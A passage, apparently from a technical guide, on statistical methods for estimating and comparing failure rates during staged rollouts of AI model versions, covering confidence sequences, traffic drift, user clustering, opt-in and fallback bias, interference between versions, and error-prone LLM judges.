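A developer who will look only a few times can get narrower intervals from a *group-sequential* design, which fixes the number of looks in advance. With three equally spaced looks, the Pocock design multiplies the standard error by 2.29 at every look, instead of the usual 1.96. The O'Brien-Fleming multiplier starts at 3.47 and falls to 2.00, so the final interval is only slightly wider than an ordinary one. Both designs rely on a normal approximation.

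For rare failures, a simple alternative is to list every total number of conversations the candidate could end with. In the running example, these are 10,000, 110,000 and 610,000 if a failed gate ends the rollout. The developer calculates an exact interval for each total, allowing each interval a third of the 5% error. All three intervals are then correct together at least 95% of the time, so the one for the final total is correct at least that often, whatever the gates decide. If the developer might also hold the candidate at 1% of traffic for another stage, the list must include the resulting totals too.

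The following table compares the 95% intervals for the candidate's failure rate, per 100,000, if failures occur at their expected numbers:

| Method | 1 failure in 10,000 | 11 in 110,000 | 61 in 610,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one planned look | 0.3 to 56 | 5.0 to 17.9 | 7.6 to 12.8 |
| Exact, three planned looks | 0.1 to 68 | 4.2 to 19.9 | 7.2 to 13.5 |
| Gamma mixture | 0 to 72 | 3.2 to 22.0 | 6.4 to 14.7 |
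| Beta(1, 1000) mixture | 0.04 to 75 | 2.9 to 23.9 | 6.1 to 15.4 |
| Uniform mixture | 0 to 149 | 1.4 to 33.4 | 4.8 to 18.1 |

The first row is valid only if the developer fixes the sample size beforehand. At the end of the ramp, planning for three looks makes the interval about 22% wider than planning for one, and the gamma mixture makes it 60% wider. The gamma mixture would therefore need roughly two and a half times as much data to match the precision of a single planned look. Howard and colleagues report similar widening for one of their sequences, which stayed within twice the width of the ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

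Wider intervals also delay promotion. If the developer requires an upper limit below 1 per 10,000, a candidate with no failures needs 30,000 conversations when there is a single planned look and about 73,000 when the Beta(1, 1000) mixture is used. A mixture with $b=10{,}000$, which is better suited to this failure rate, reduces the 73,000 to about 47,000.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, point out that a confidence sequence remains valid for unlimited sample sizes, so much of its width is there to cover looks that will never happen. Their *confidence horizon* is valid at every sample size from $m$ to $\Delta m$, where the developer chooses the first look $m$ and the multiple $\Delta$ in advance. It is the ordinary interval when $\Delta=1$ and a confidence sequence when $\Delta$ is unlimited. One version is a continuous form of the Pocock design, and another is a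 continuous form of the O'Brien-Fleming design. In the O'Brien-Fleming version, the multiplier at $\Delta m$ is at most 2.24, which is 14% more than for an ordinary interval, even if the developer looks after every conversation.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith prove that confidence horizons and group-sequential designs also work for martingale-dependent data, and apply their method to an experiment with adaptive Neyman allocation. The candidate's conversations in the running example would fit a window with $m=10{,}000$ and $\Delta=61$. The guarantee is only approximate and improves as $m$ grows. The same is true of the *asymptotic confidence sequences* in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), whose width adapts to the variance as an ordinary interval's does. Neither method is reliable at the first look, where only one failure is expected. A developer could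 start the window later, once more failures have accumulated, but would then need an exact method for the gate after stage 1.

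## Which assumptions fail on live traffic?

With confidence sequences, the developer does not have to decide in advance when to look at the data. The remaining assumptions are about the traffic, and four of them often fail on a live service: failure rates stay constant, conversations are independent, every assignment probability is known and above zero, and no conversation influences another.

The methods differ most in what must stay constant over time and in whether the developer must know the traffic shares:

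| Method | What must stay constant | Must the developer know the shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled failure rates | Both failure rates | No |
| BOLS | The margin | No, but they must not change within a stage |
| Comparison of failures alone | The ratio of the failure rates | Yes |
| Square-root weights | The version's failure rate | Yes |
| Plain IPW | Nothing | Yes |
| Beta mixture | The version's failure rate | No |
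| Gamma mixture | Nothing, but it covers only the traffic the version received | No |

None of them gives a reliable forecast for all traffic unless software assigns conversations at random.

### Stable traffic

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and the developer raises the candidate's share from 1% on the first day to 50% on the second. Both versions fail in 1 of every 10,000 conversations on the first day and in 3 on the second, perhaps because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) has spread online. The expected counts are:

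| | Candidate conversations | Candidate failures | Incumbent conversations | Incumbent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 990,000 | 99 |
| Day 2 | 500,000 | 150 | 500,000 | 150 |
| Both days | 510,000 | 151 | 1,490,000 | 249 |
| Pooled rate per 10,000 | | 2.96 | | 1.67 |

As in the earlier drift example, pooling makes two equally safe versions look different, with the candidate appearing to fail 77% more often than the incumbent. The false difference of 1.29 per 10,000 is almost five standard errors from zero, and more traffic would make it look even more certain.

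Drift in the other direction is more dangerous. If failures fall from 3 per 10,000 to 1 per 10,000 while the candidate's share of traffic rises, two equally safe versions have pooled rates of 1.04 per 10,000 for the candidate and 2.33 for the incumbent. A candidate that fails 2.2 times as often as the incumbent would then look just as safe.

BOLS avoids both errors because it compares the versions within each day. In the example, its estimate is zero, with a 95% half-width of 0.71 per 10,000. Drift within a day is harmless as long as the share stays constant, because both versions then receive the same mix of conversations. But if the developer raises the share at noon, the morning and afternoon must count as separate stages. A dashboard that reports by calendar day would combine them and bring the error back.

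The candidate's failure rate on all traffic over the two days is 2.0 per 10,000. Plain IPW estimates this rate with a half-width of about 1.0, but stage-wise margins don't give it. Square-root weights give 2.75 for the candidate and 1.83 for the incumbent, because they favour the periods in which a version had more traffic. The difference between these two figures is a false margin of 0.92.

*Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* explains why plain IPW works under drift. Most of the theory in earlier sections treats outcomes as random draws from a population, while the design-based approach treats them as fixed. Each conversation either would or would not contain a failure if the candidate handled it, and likewise for the incumbent. Only the assignment to a version is random. Failure rates can then drift in any way, because the target is the average over the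 conversations that took place.

The paper simulates how adaptive weights perform under drift. Across 200 observations, outcomes rose from about 1 to 200 under one arm and from about 2 to 400 under the other. After the first 50 observations, the arm with the better record had an 80% chance of getting each new one. The true average difference was about 100. Plain IPW had an average error of −0.8, while Hadad and colleagues' weights had an average error of 17.0 because late, high outcomes counted more heavily for the better arm and early, low outcomes counted more heavily for the other.

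The design-based intervals are slightly too wide, by about 2% for the candidate's rate in the two-day example. The greater problem is that the paper proves a normal limit only if the traffic shares settle down or depend only on recent observations. The shares in a three-stage ramp do neither when a gate's decision is uncertain, because one stage's results can determine the share for the next million conversations. The paper also covers assignment in groups, but its large-sample results require many groups, so they do not apply if the three stages are treated as three groups.

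### When the margin itself changes

Suppose the candidate fails 1.5 times as often as the incumbent on both days. The margin is then 0.5 per 10,000 on the first day and 1.5 on the second, an average of 1.0 over all traffic. The BOLS average depends on the traffic shares, so it is about 1.26 if the developer raises the candidate's share to 50% and 0.87 if the share stays at 1%.

The developer therefore has to specify the average before the rollout, such as one that weights each day by its total traffic. Zhang and colleagues construct simultaneous intervals for the separate stages, which can be combined into a safe interval for that average. Averaging their limits with equal weights gives 1.0 ± 1.8 per 10,000, compared with a half-width of 0.8 for BOLS. Most of the extra width comes from the first day, when the candidate had only 10,000 conversations. In this example, the ratio of the failure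 rates is 1.5 on both days, so a comparison of failures alone doesn't require choosing an average.

A confidence sequence can also allow for a margin that drifts over time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) builds on a design by Liang and Bojinov that mixes a purely random split with an adaptive one. If the average margin so far settles at a nonzero value, the sequence eventually excludes zero. The results also hold when the developer assigns traffic in batches.

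A precise estimate of the average margin can still lead to the wrong decision about whether to promote the candidate today. If the margin was −2 per 10,000 yesterday and is +1 today, the average over equal traffic is −0.5, although the candidate is now the less safe version. In *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sahu and Wells (2026) study intervals for the current margin and point out that protecting against repeated looks does not correct for outdated data.

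Their main result is how much data it takes to estimate the current margin precisely. Suppose failure rates can drift steadily by at most $L$ over the whole rollout, and the developer wants an interval of width $w$. Data older than a fraction $w/L$ of the rollout may be wrong by as much as $w$. The developer must therefore collect roughly $1/w^2$ fresh observations of every version in each of about $L/w$ periods, or roughly $L/w^3$ per version. Halving the width takes eight times as much data, compared with four times when nothing drifts.

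Sahu and Wells prove that even if the same version is always better, a developer who wants to keep measuring how much better it currently is has to keep sending some users to the worse version long after the choice is clear. The developer must also assume in advance how quickly failure rates can change. A rule that sends little traffic to the worse version may not collect enough recent data to rule out faster change, so the intervals may have to be wide even if the rates turn out to be constant.

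### Product changes during a rollout

Failure rates also move because the developer changes the product. The complaints that Anthropic traced in April 2026 concerned the quality of its coding product and not safety, but the same pattern would disturb a safety rollout:

| Change | Dates | Models affected | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default |
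| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions resumed after an hour idle |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | All users of those models in the product |

According to Anthropic, "each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, its engineers struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce.

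The instruction to write shorter answers went live together with Opus 4.7. Comparing Opus 4.7 after 16 April with Opus 4.6 the week before would therefore have mixed the effect of the new model with the effect of the instruction. One test in a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop for both models when the instruction was present. A side-by-side comparison would have given both models the same instruction.

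Side-by-side comparison doesn't help when a change reaches only one version. Anthropic has added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that its coding product reads, to ensure that model-specific changes reach only the model they target. This is sensible, but such a change can alter the margin in the middle of a stage. A "version" in a rollout therefore has to include the system prompt, default settings and surrounding software as well as the model. If any of these changes for only one version, the margin may no longer be constant, and the developer needs to start a new stage.

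### Independent conversations

The ordinary interval, BOLS and the exact methods all treat conversations as separate pieces of evidence. In reality, the same person may have dozens of conversations, and someone who is trying to misuse the model may succeed repeatedly. Suppose each user has $m$ conversations and the correlation between failures in any two of them is $\rho$. If all of a user's conversations go to the same version, the variance of that version's failure rate is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor called the *design effect*:

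$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 1.95 times what it would be if the conversations were independent. The candidate's 610,000 conversations in the running example therefore give about as much information as 313,000 independent ones, and the half-width of its interval should be 3.5 per 100,000 instead of 2.5. Ignoring the correlation would produce nominal 95% intervals that contain the true rate only about 84% of the time.

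For rare failures, a correlation of 0.05 is large. If one of a user's conversations fails, each of the others has about a 5% chance of failing, which is 500 times the usual rate of 1 in 10,000. The other 19 conversations then contain 0.95 failures on average. For rare failures, the design effect is therefore the average number of failures per affected user, with each user counted once per failure.

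We can estimate the design effect from the failures alone as $\sum_u X_u^2/\sum_u X_u$, where $X_u$ is the number of failures for user $u$. Suppose 51 of the candidate's 61 failures come from 51 different users and the other ten come from one additional user. The design effect is then $(51+100)/61$, or about 2.5, so the 61 failures provide about as much information as 25 independent ones.

Heavy users also matter when the average number of conversations per user is modest. If 99 users have ten conversations each and one has 1,010, the mean is still 20, but $m$ in the formula should be averaged over conversations rather than users, which gives 515. With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect rises to almost 27.

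Uber ran into this problem while building a system to monitor staged rollouts of its apps. Feng and Zhao, two of the company's data scientists, tried three tests on metrics such as the proportion of sessions that led to a trip, with a target of 5% false alarms. An ordinary t-test raised false alarms 50% of the time, because it is not designed for repeated checks of the same data. A sequential test that assumed independent sessions still raised them just over 30% of the time, because sessions from the same user were highly correlated. Correcting the variance for this correlation brought the rate down to 5%.

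The correction was a *delete-a-group jackknife*. The analyst divides users into groups, keeping all of a user's sessions in the same group, and recalculates the estimate after leaving out each group in turn. If a few users largely determine the estimate, it changes a lot when their group is left out, which increases the calculated variance.

However, a jackknife accounts only for clusters that have already appeared in the data. If the candidate has no failures in stage 1, every recalculated estimate is zero, and so is the estimated variance. For 10,000 independent conversations with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 failures per 10,000. But if those conversations come from only 500 users, the rule can be applied only to users, and the upper limit is about 0.6% of users affected. In the worst case, every conversation from an affected user fails, which raises the limit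 to 60 failures per 10,000 conversations.

Confidence sequences still have this problem, as Uber's result with a sequential test illustrates. The gamma mixture stays valid when failures cluster because it uses each conversation's probability of failure given everything that came before. But those probabilities rise once a persistent misuser is routed to the candidate, so the rate it covers depends on which users the candidate happened to get and may differ from the rate among future users.

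The analysis of the margin depends heavily on whether the software assigns conversations or users to versions. If it assigns each conversation separately, a misuser's conversations spread over both versions in proportion to the versions' traffic shares. The design-based theory then applies directly, since it allows any pattern of outcomes as long as the assignments are random. The interval describes the margin on the conversations that took place, and a forecast for other users must still allow for clustering. If the software assigns whole users, as it must to give each person a consistent product, the user is the unit of analysis for both the interval and the forecast.

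Assigning whole users also links the stages, because in many ramps users who get the candidate early keep it as its share rises. With 20 conversations per user in each stage, the candidate has 500 users in stage 1, 5,000 in stage 2 and 25,000 in stage 3, so a tenth of its stage 2 users and a fifth of its stage 3 users carry over from the stage before. If a persistent misuser was among the first 500, the errors in all three stages tend to be positive, but BOLS treats them as independent.

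One remedy is to draw a fresh random set of users for each stage, although this moves some users back to the incumbent. Another is to compare only the users who have just moved to the candidate with those who could have moved but stayed on the incumbent. Both groups had used the incumbent until then and were split at random. In stage 3, this comparison discards a fifth of the candidate's data.

Clustering can also come from the servers. In August 2025, some requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a different context length, the amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the resulting decline in quality from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), also from Anthropic, reports that the misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests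 at first and 16% at the peak. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The routing was "sticky", so once a request reached the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

Stickiness changes how failures are spread across users, even if the overall rate stays the same. Suppose 0.8% of requests fail and every user sends 100. If requests failed independently, 55% of users would have at least one failure, but fewer than 1% would have more than three. With complete stickiness, 0.8% of users would have all 100 requests fail. The design effect is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

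The rate also differed between platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A developer who released a candidate on one platform and kept the incumbent on another would therefore be comparing servers as well as models. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect user reports to recent infrastructure changes. When complaints increased on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately link them to a routine load balancing change made that day. Logging the server configuration for every conversation, along with the model name, would let an analyst make that link.

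### Known and positive assignment probabilities

People can choose each version's share of traffic, as long as software then assigns conversations at random and records the new share. The assumption of random assignment fails when people choose which version handles a particular conversation, or when that choice depends on the conversation's features.

Letting users opt in to a new model is a common way for two equally safe versions to end up with different failure rates. Suppose 5% of a service's million conversations come from users who opted in to the candidate, and the candidate also gets a random 1% of the rest. With either version, 4 in every 10,000 conversations fail among opt-in users, who experiment more, compared with 1 in 10,000 among everyone else. The candidate then fails in 3.5 of every 10,000 conversations and the incumbent in 1.0, because 84% of the candidate's conversations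 come from opt-in users.

The remedy depends on what the developer wants to estimate. For the margin, the developer should exclude the opt-in users, because the incumbent never served them and so there is no comparison data. The result then applies only to the other 95% of traffic. The developer can still estimate the candidate's own failure rate on all traffic, because the candidate had a positive probability of handling every kind of conversation. With probabilities of 1 for opt-in conversations and 1% for the others, the IPW estimate averages the correct 1.15 per 10,000.

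Customers who pin their software to a particular version are never assigned the candidate. If they account for 30% of traffic, the data cannot rule out that the candidate would fail in every one of their conversations, so without further assumptions the upper limit on its failure rate across all traffic is at least 30%. The developer can restrict the claim to unpinned customers, or assume that the ratio of the candidate's failure rate to the incumbent's is the same for pinned and unpinned customers. If the candidate fails 1.5 times as often as the incumbent in the randomised traffic, and the incumbent's rate for pinned customers is 0.2 per 10,000 conversations, the candidate's forecast rate for them is 0.3 per 10,000. The report should then state that this figure rests on an assumption about customers who have never used the candidate.

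Fallbacks are harder to notice. A service may hand a conversation from the candidate to the incumbent when the candidate is overloaded or a filter flags the topic. In the earlier example, one conversation in ten is sensitive, and both versions fail in 8.2 per 10,000 sensitive conversations and 0.2 per 10,000 others. If half of the candidate's sensitive conversations fall back to the incumbent, the candidate's failure rate among the conversations it answers is 0.62 per 10,000, which is 38% lower than the 1.0 it would have if it answered them all.

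Counting each conversation under the version it was originally assigned to restores the correct comparison of 1.0 with 1.0. Medical statisticians call this *intention to treat*. It measures the candidate together with its fallback, which is what users experience during the rollout. But if the developer retires the incumbent after full release, the candidate will have to answer the fallback conversations itself. The measured rate then predicts the rate after release only if the fallback makes no difference, as in this example, where both versions are equally safe.

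Undocumented overrides are only sometimes detectable. Suppose the log gives the candidate's share as 10% for a stage of a million conversations, but an engineer cut it to 1% halfway through. The candidate then receives 55,000 conversations instead of 100,000. IPW gives every failure a weight of 10, but failures in the second half should have a weight of 100, so the estimate is 45% too low. This mistake is easy to catch by counting the candidate's conversations, because chance would rarely move the total more than about 600 from 100,000. Lindon and Malek's test of the traffic split would detect it quickly.

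Suppose 50 of the candidate's 5,000 users complain and support staff move them back to the incumbent. At 20 conversations per user, the candidate loses 1,000 of its 100,000 conversations. That is less than one standard deviation of the total under random assignment by user, so checking the totals would not reveal the move. If those 50 users would have had half of the candidate's remaining failures, the measured failure rate from then on is about half what it should be. Analysts can correct for this by counting these users under their original version, but only if someone recorded the original assignment. Even then, the analysis can understate the candidate's failures, because these users now have their conversations with the incumbent.

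Confidence intervals can also be unreliable when an arm's assignment probability is known and positive but very small. In another simulation in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, the arm with the worse record became progressively less likely to receive new observations. The 95% interval for the difference between arms covered the true value 94.9% of the time when that probability fell to about 20% by the end of 200 observations, but only 75.4% of the time when it fell below 1%.

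### Influence between versions

All the methods also assume that the version handling one conversation doesn't affect the outcome of another. Zhang and colleagues, for example, require the expected outcome in each stage to be independent of earlier outcomes and assignments. Even the design-based theory, which tolerates any drift, needs this assumption, because a conversation's outcome isn't fixed if it depends on which version the user had earlier.

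Misuse can break the assumption when users can choose between versions. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is an attempt at misuse. The incumbent gives in to 10% of these attempts and the candidate to 5%. Everyone who is refused tries once more, and they have learned to pick the incumbent for the second attempt. With a candidate share of 10%, the expected failures per 10,000 conversations are:

| | Candidate | Incumbent | Margin |
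|---|---|---|---|
| During the rollout | 0.50 | 2.00 | −1.50 |
| If each version served everyone | 0.97 | 1.90 | −0.92 |

The candidate is safer, but the rollout exaggerates the difference. During the rollout, the incumbent receives all second attempts, including those that followed a refusal by the candidate. After full release, the candidate receives the second attempts, and its failure rate almost doubles even though the model is unchanged.

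If the candidate is the weaker version, misuse shifts towards it and the distortion is much larger. A candidate that complies with 20% of attempts would fail at 3.6 per 10,000 if it served everyone. With 10% of the traffic and all the second attempts, it would fail at 19.6 per 10,000. A gate would be right to stop this candidate, but the measured rate would overstate its failure rate after full release.

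Assigning each user permanently to one version solves the problem in this example. Second attempts then go to the same version as the first, and the measured rates match the second row of the table. Permanent assignment also prevents a user's saved history with one version from influencing the other. However, the unit of analysis becomes the user, so the effective sample is smaller. People with several accounts can still move between versions, and a jailbreak found on one version may spread to users of the other.

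Versions can also influence each other through shared data. When two recommendation algorithms learn from the same log of user behaviour, each one's performance depends partly on data that the other generated. Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Data from a large test on a global recommender system confirmed that it affects estimates in practice. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that such experiments are widespread in the industry, partly because the people running them don't realise they are violating an assumption. The problem also arises when a developer compares two traffic rules that learn from the same results, as *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains.

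A safety filter that both versions share could cause the same bias. If the developer retrains it daily on recent failures while the candidate has 1% of the traffic, almost all the training examples come from the incumbent. The filter gets better at catching the incumbent's failures but may miss the candidate's. At full release, most training examples would come from the candidate, so the margin measured during the rollout could overstate the candidate's risk.

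Brennan and colleagues simulated three remedies: assigning whole clusters of users to the same algorithm, letting each algorithm learn only from its own users' data, and dividing both the users and the items available for recommendation. All three reduced the bias somewhat but created new problems. For instance, an algorithm that learns only from its own users has less data. A separate safety filter for a candidate with a 1% share and one expected failure would have almost no examples to learn from.

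### Influence on future prompts

Users also adapt to the model over time. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes treating a deployed language model as a dependent process rather than a series of separate prompts and answers. Each interaction consists of a prompt $P_t$, a response $R_t$ and any feedback $U_t$ from users or tools. The prompt may depend on the entire history, and the response depends on both. For example, a user who gets a refusal rephrases the request, and a tool's answer becomes part of the next prompt.

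A user's tenth prompt depends on the first nine answers, so the natural unit of analysis is the whole sequence of interactions. Counting failures per conversation partly accounts for this. If users continue across several conversations, the developer can instead count the users who had at least one failure during a stage and compare these counts between versions. This comparison includes the effects of whatever users learned from their version during the stage.

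Even a perfect comparison of users can't show how people will behave once everyone has the candidate. At a 1% share, few people are looking for its weaknesses, and methods for exploiting them have had little time to spread. The failure rate may be higher at full release, and no weighting of the early data can correct for attacks that nobody has invented yet. A longer stage gives users more time to find weaknesses, but fewer people will be looking than at full release.

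Xie therefore recommends continuing to monitor after release with *change-point detection*, which raises an alarm when a running statistic crosses a threshold. The classic version uses a cumulative sum. For example, to detect a rise from 1 to 2 failures per 10,000 conversations, the developer adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for every failure and subtracts 1 for every 10,000 conversations, resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. The sum tends to fall back towards zero at the old rate, but at the doubled rate it rises by about 0.39 per 10,000 conversations on average until it reaches the threshold. The developer sets the threshold according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

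The developer can monitor something other than failures, such as refusals, user corrections or the error rate in a particular group. Xie suggests that after an alarm, guarantees from the earlier period may have to be suspended and rebuilt from new data. In a rollout, this would mean withdrawing the published interval for the candidate's failure rate and starting a new stage, with some users still on the incumbent for comparison.

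## What if the failures themselves are miscounted?

All the methods so far assume that failures are counted correctly. But a rollout can produce too many conversations for people to read, so developers usually count failures with a *judge*, which is either a classifier or a language model instructed to recognise them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, describes language-model graders that checked whether answers to production-like conversations broke the company's policies. The rollout data then record the judge's flags, so an interval with perfect coverage of the flagged rate can still miss the failure rate if the judge makes mistakes.

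### From flags to failures

A judge's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a conversation that contains a failure. Its *specificity* is the probability that it does not flag a safe conversation. Its *false-positive rate* is one minus its specificity. These measures do not depend on how common failures are, but the share of flags that are correct does (*trajectory-judge*, 2026).

If $p$ is the true failure rate, the flagged rate is

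$$f=\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p),$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{f+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to failures.

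Suppose the true failure rate is 1 per 10,000 and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 per 1,000. A million conversations then contain 100 failures, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags about 1,000 safe conversations, so about 92% of its flags are false.

Small changes in the false-positive rate can therefore outweigh large changes in safety. The table shows rates per 10,000 for four candidates. The last column corrects the flagged rate using the judge's error rates for the incumbent.

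| Candidate | True failure rate | False-positive rate | Flagged rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the incumbent | 1 | 10 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| Twice as many failures | 2 | 10 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| Equally safe, but in a style that causes more false alarms | 1 | 12 | 12.9 | 3.2 |
| Twice as many failures, but fewer false alarms | 2 | 9 | 10.8 | 0.9 |

The third candidate's flagged rate is 2 per 10,000 higher than the incumbent's, although the two are equally safe. With 500,000 conversations per version, as in the last stage of the running example, the 95% interval for the difference in flagged rates would be about 0.6 to 3.4 per 10,000. More traffic would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that the candidate is less safe. The fourth candidate fails twice as often as the incumbent but has a slightly lower flagged rate.

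The same problem affects a gate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses estimates of the judge's error rates to convert a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate. With the judge's error rates on the incumbent, a limit of 3 failures per 10,000 becomes 12.7 flags per 10,000. The third candidate would exceed this limit on average, even though its failure rate is only a third of what the developer will accept.

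Judges can also miss most failures. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether language models leave out important medical information. Its main judge gave a harm score of zero to 477 of the 551 responses that a more structured evaluation marked as harmful omissions. If the structured evaluation was right, the judge's sensitivity was about 13%.

### What the correction costs

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates from conversations that people have labelled, and the interval must allow for this. Suppose people have labelled $m_0$ safe conversations and $m_1$ failures, and the judge has read $n$ conversations from the rollout. Writing $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

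$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0}+p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

They also adjust the counts slightly to improve coverage in small samples. In one of their examples, where the judge has error rates of 10% and 30%, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide.

Rare failures are much harder to measure precisely. The term for sensitivity almost vanishes because it contains $p^2$, but the term for specificity remains. With 610,000 candidate conversations and perfect labels, the half-width in the running example would be 0.25 per 10,000. With the judge's flags and exactly known error rates, it would be 0.92. If the false-positive rate is estimated from 10,000 labelled safe conversations, the half-width rises to 7.0, which is seven times the failure rate. The developer would do better to ignore the judge and have people label 10,000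 random candidate conversations, which gives a half-width of about 2.

Other methods try to estimate the failure rate more precisely from the same labels. *Prediction-powered inference* starts with the failure rate in a random human-labelled sample, then adjusts it according to whether the judge flagged a larger or smaller share of conversations in that sample than in all traffic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a refined version, PPI++, more reliable than the classical correction, especially when the judge was poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared both approaches and several others in simulations with judges whose sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error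 rates together, restricting the error rates to a plausible range. This adds some bias but reduces variance, and the basic method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%.

None of these methods helps much when most flags are false. The gain from an ideally tuned prediction-powered estimate depends on the squared correlation between flags and failures, which is only 0.07 in the example. Adding the judge's verdicts therefore helps about as much as collecting 8% more human labels.

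The judge is far more useful for finding conversations that people should read. In the running example, it flags about 665 of the candidate's 610,000 conversations, and reviewers can check them all. That removes the false positives and leaves about 55 confirmed failures, or 0.9 per 10,000 with a half-width of 0.24. This count still omits the failures that the judge missed, but if it misses the same fraction for both versions, the ratio of their confirmed failures is still correct on average. Reviewers also make mistakes. When OpenAI validated a factuality grader, people agreed with it on 75% of claims, and a closer look at the disagreements suggested that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

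### When judge accuracy differs between versions

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge's error rates on the incumbent and reuse them for the candidate. Lee and colleagues show that the classical correction stays valid when the mix of conversations changes if the judge's verdict depends only on whether a failure occurred. This assumption often doesn't hold when the model changes.

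Writing style alone can affect a judge's accuracy. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 model responses in different styles, and human annotators confirmed that this almost never changed whether a response was harmful. When the responses were rewritten in a storytelling style, one safety judge missed 36% of the harmful ones instead of 12%, and another's false-positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording misled most of the judges it tested.

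A drop in the judge's sensitivity matters even if reviewers check every flag. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 per 10,000 for both models, and the candidate's style lowers the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 66%. Reviewers will then confirm 0.66 failures per 10,000 for the candidate and 0.90 for the incumbent, so the candidate will look 27% safer.

More capable models may cause this kind of error. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with software tests for 35 configurations of a coding agent, most running on different language models, on the same 250 tasks. The three judges typically accepted 40% to 66% of the code changes that failed the tests, and accepted more failures from more capable agents, even on the same task. The study is observational and concerns coding rather than safety, but it suggests that a better model's remaining failures can be harder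 to spot.

Li also examined 20 upgrades from one version to another. The judges' raw verdicts were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points on the change in success rate. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points. If $\delta$ is the part of the difference in flagged rates caused only by the change in the judge's accuracy, the error after the correction is $\delta/J$. For a typical agent, $J$ was only about 0.2 to 0.4, so the correction multiplied $\delta$ by about 2.5 to 5. It also magnified the sampling noise in the estimated error rates. The raw verdicts ranked the 35 agents broadly correctly and never reversed a clear difference with confidence, but eight of the 60 comparisons showed an improvement that the software tests could not establish.

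Correcting two models' scores with shared error rates can confidently reverse their ranking. On a set of biology questions, Fiedler compared two models whose accuracy differed by 4.8 points. When the error rates came from only one model, the corrected estimates put the more accurate model 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. On mathematics questions, however, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two almost equally accurate models.

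$J$ is too coarse a check for rare failures. When the false-positive rate rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000, $J$ only falls from 0.8990 to 0.8988, but the corrected failure rate triples. The developer must compare the false-positive rates themselves, and distinguishing these two rates reliably takes about 430,000 labelled safe conversations per version. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 66% takes only about 43 known failures per version, but finding that many by random sampling also means labelling about 430,000 conversations. The candidate's first stage has only 10,000 conversations. Testing the judge on failures collected elsewhere takes much less labelling, but the developer must then assume that those failures resemble the candidate's.

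Using more judges does not necessarily help. *GAUGE* (2026) studied evaluations of customer-facing agents with simulated users. For pairs of nearly equal agents, the average of four judges was wrong as often as the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Recalibrating the judge with human labels improved its validity on the data used for fitting but not on held-out data. Declining to rank agents whose scores were too close did help, halving the error rate among the remaining pairs from 31% to about 15%. A rollout could similarly treat a small difference in flags as undecided.

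### Choosing which conversations to review

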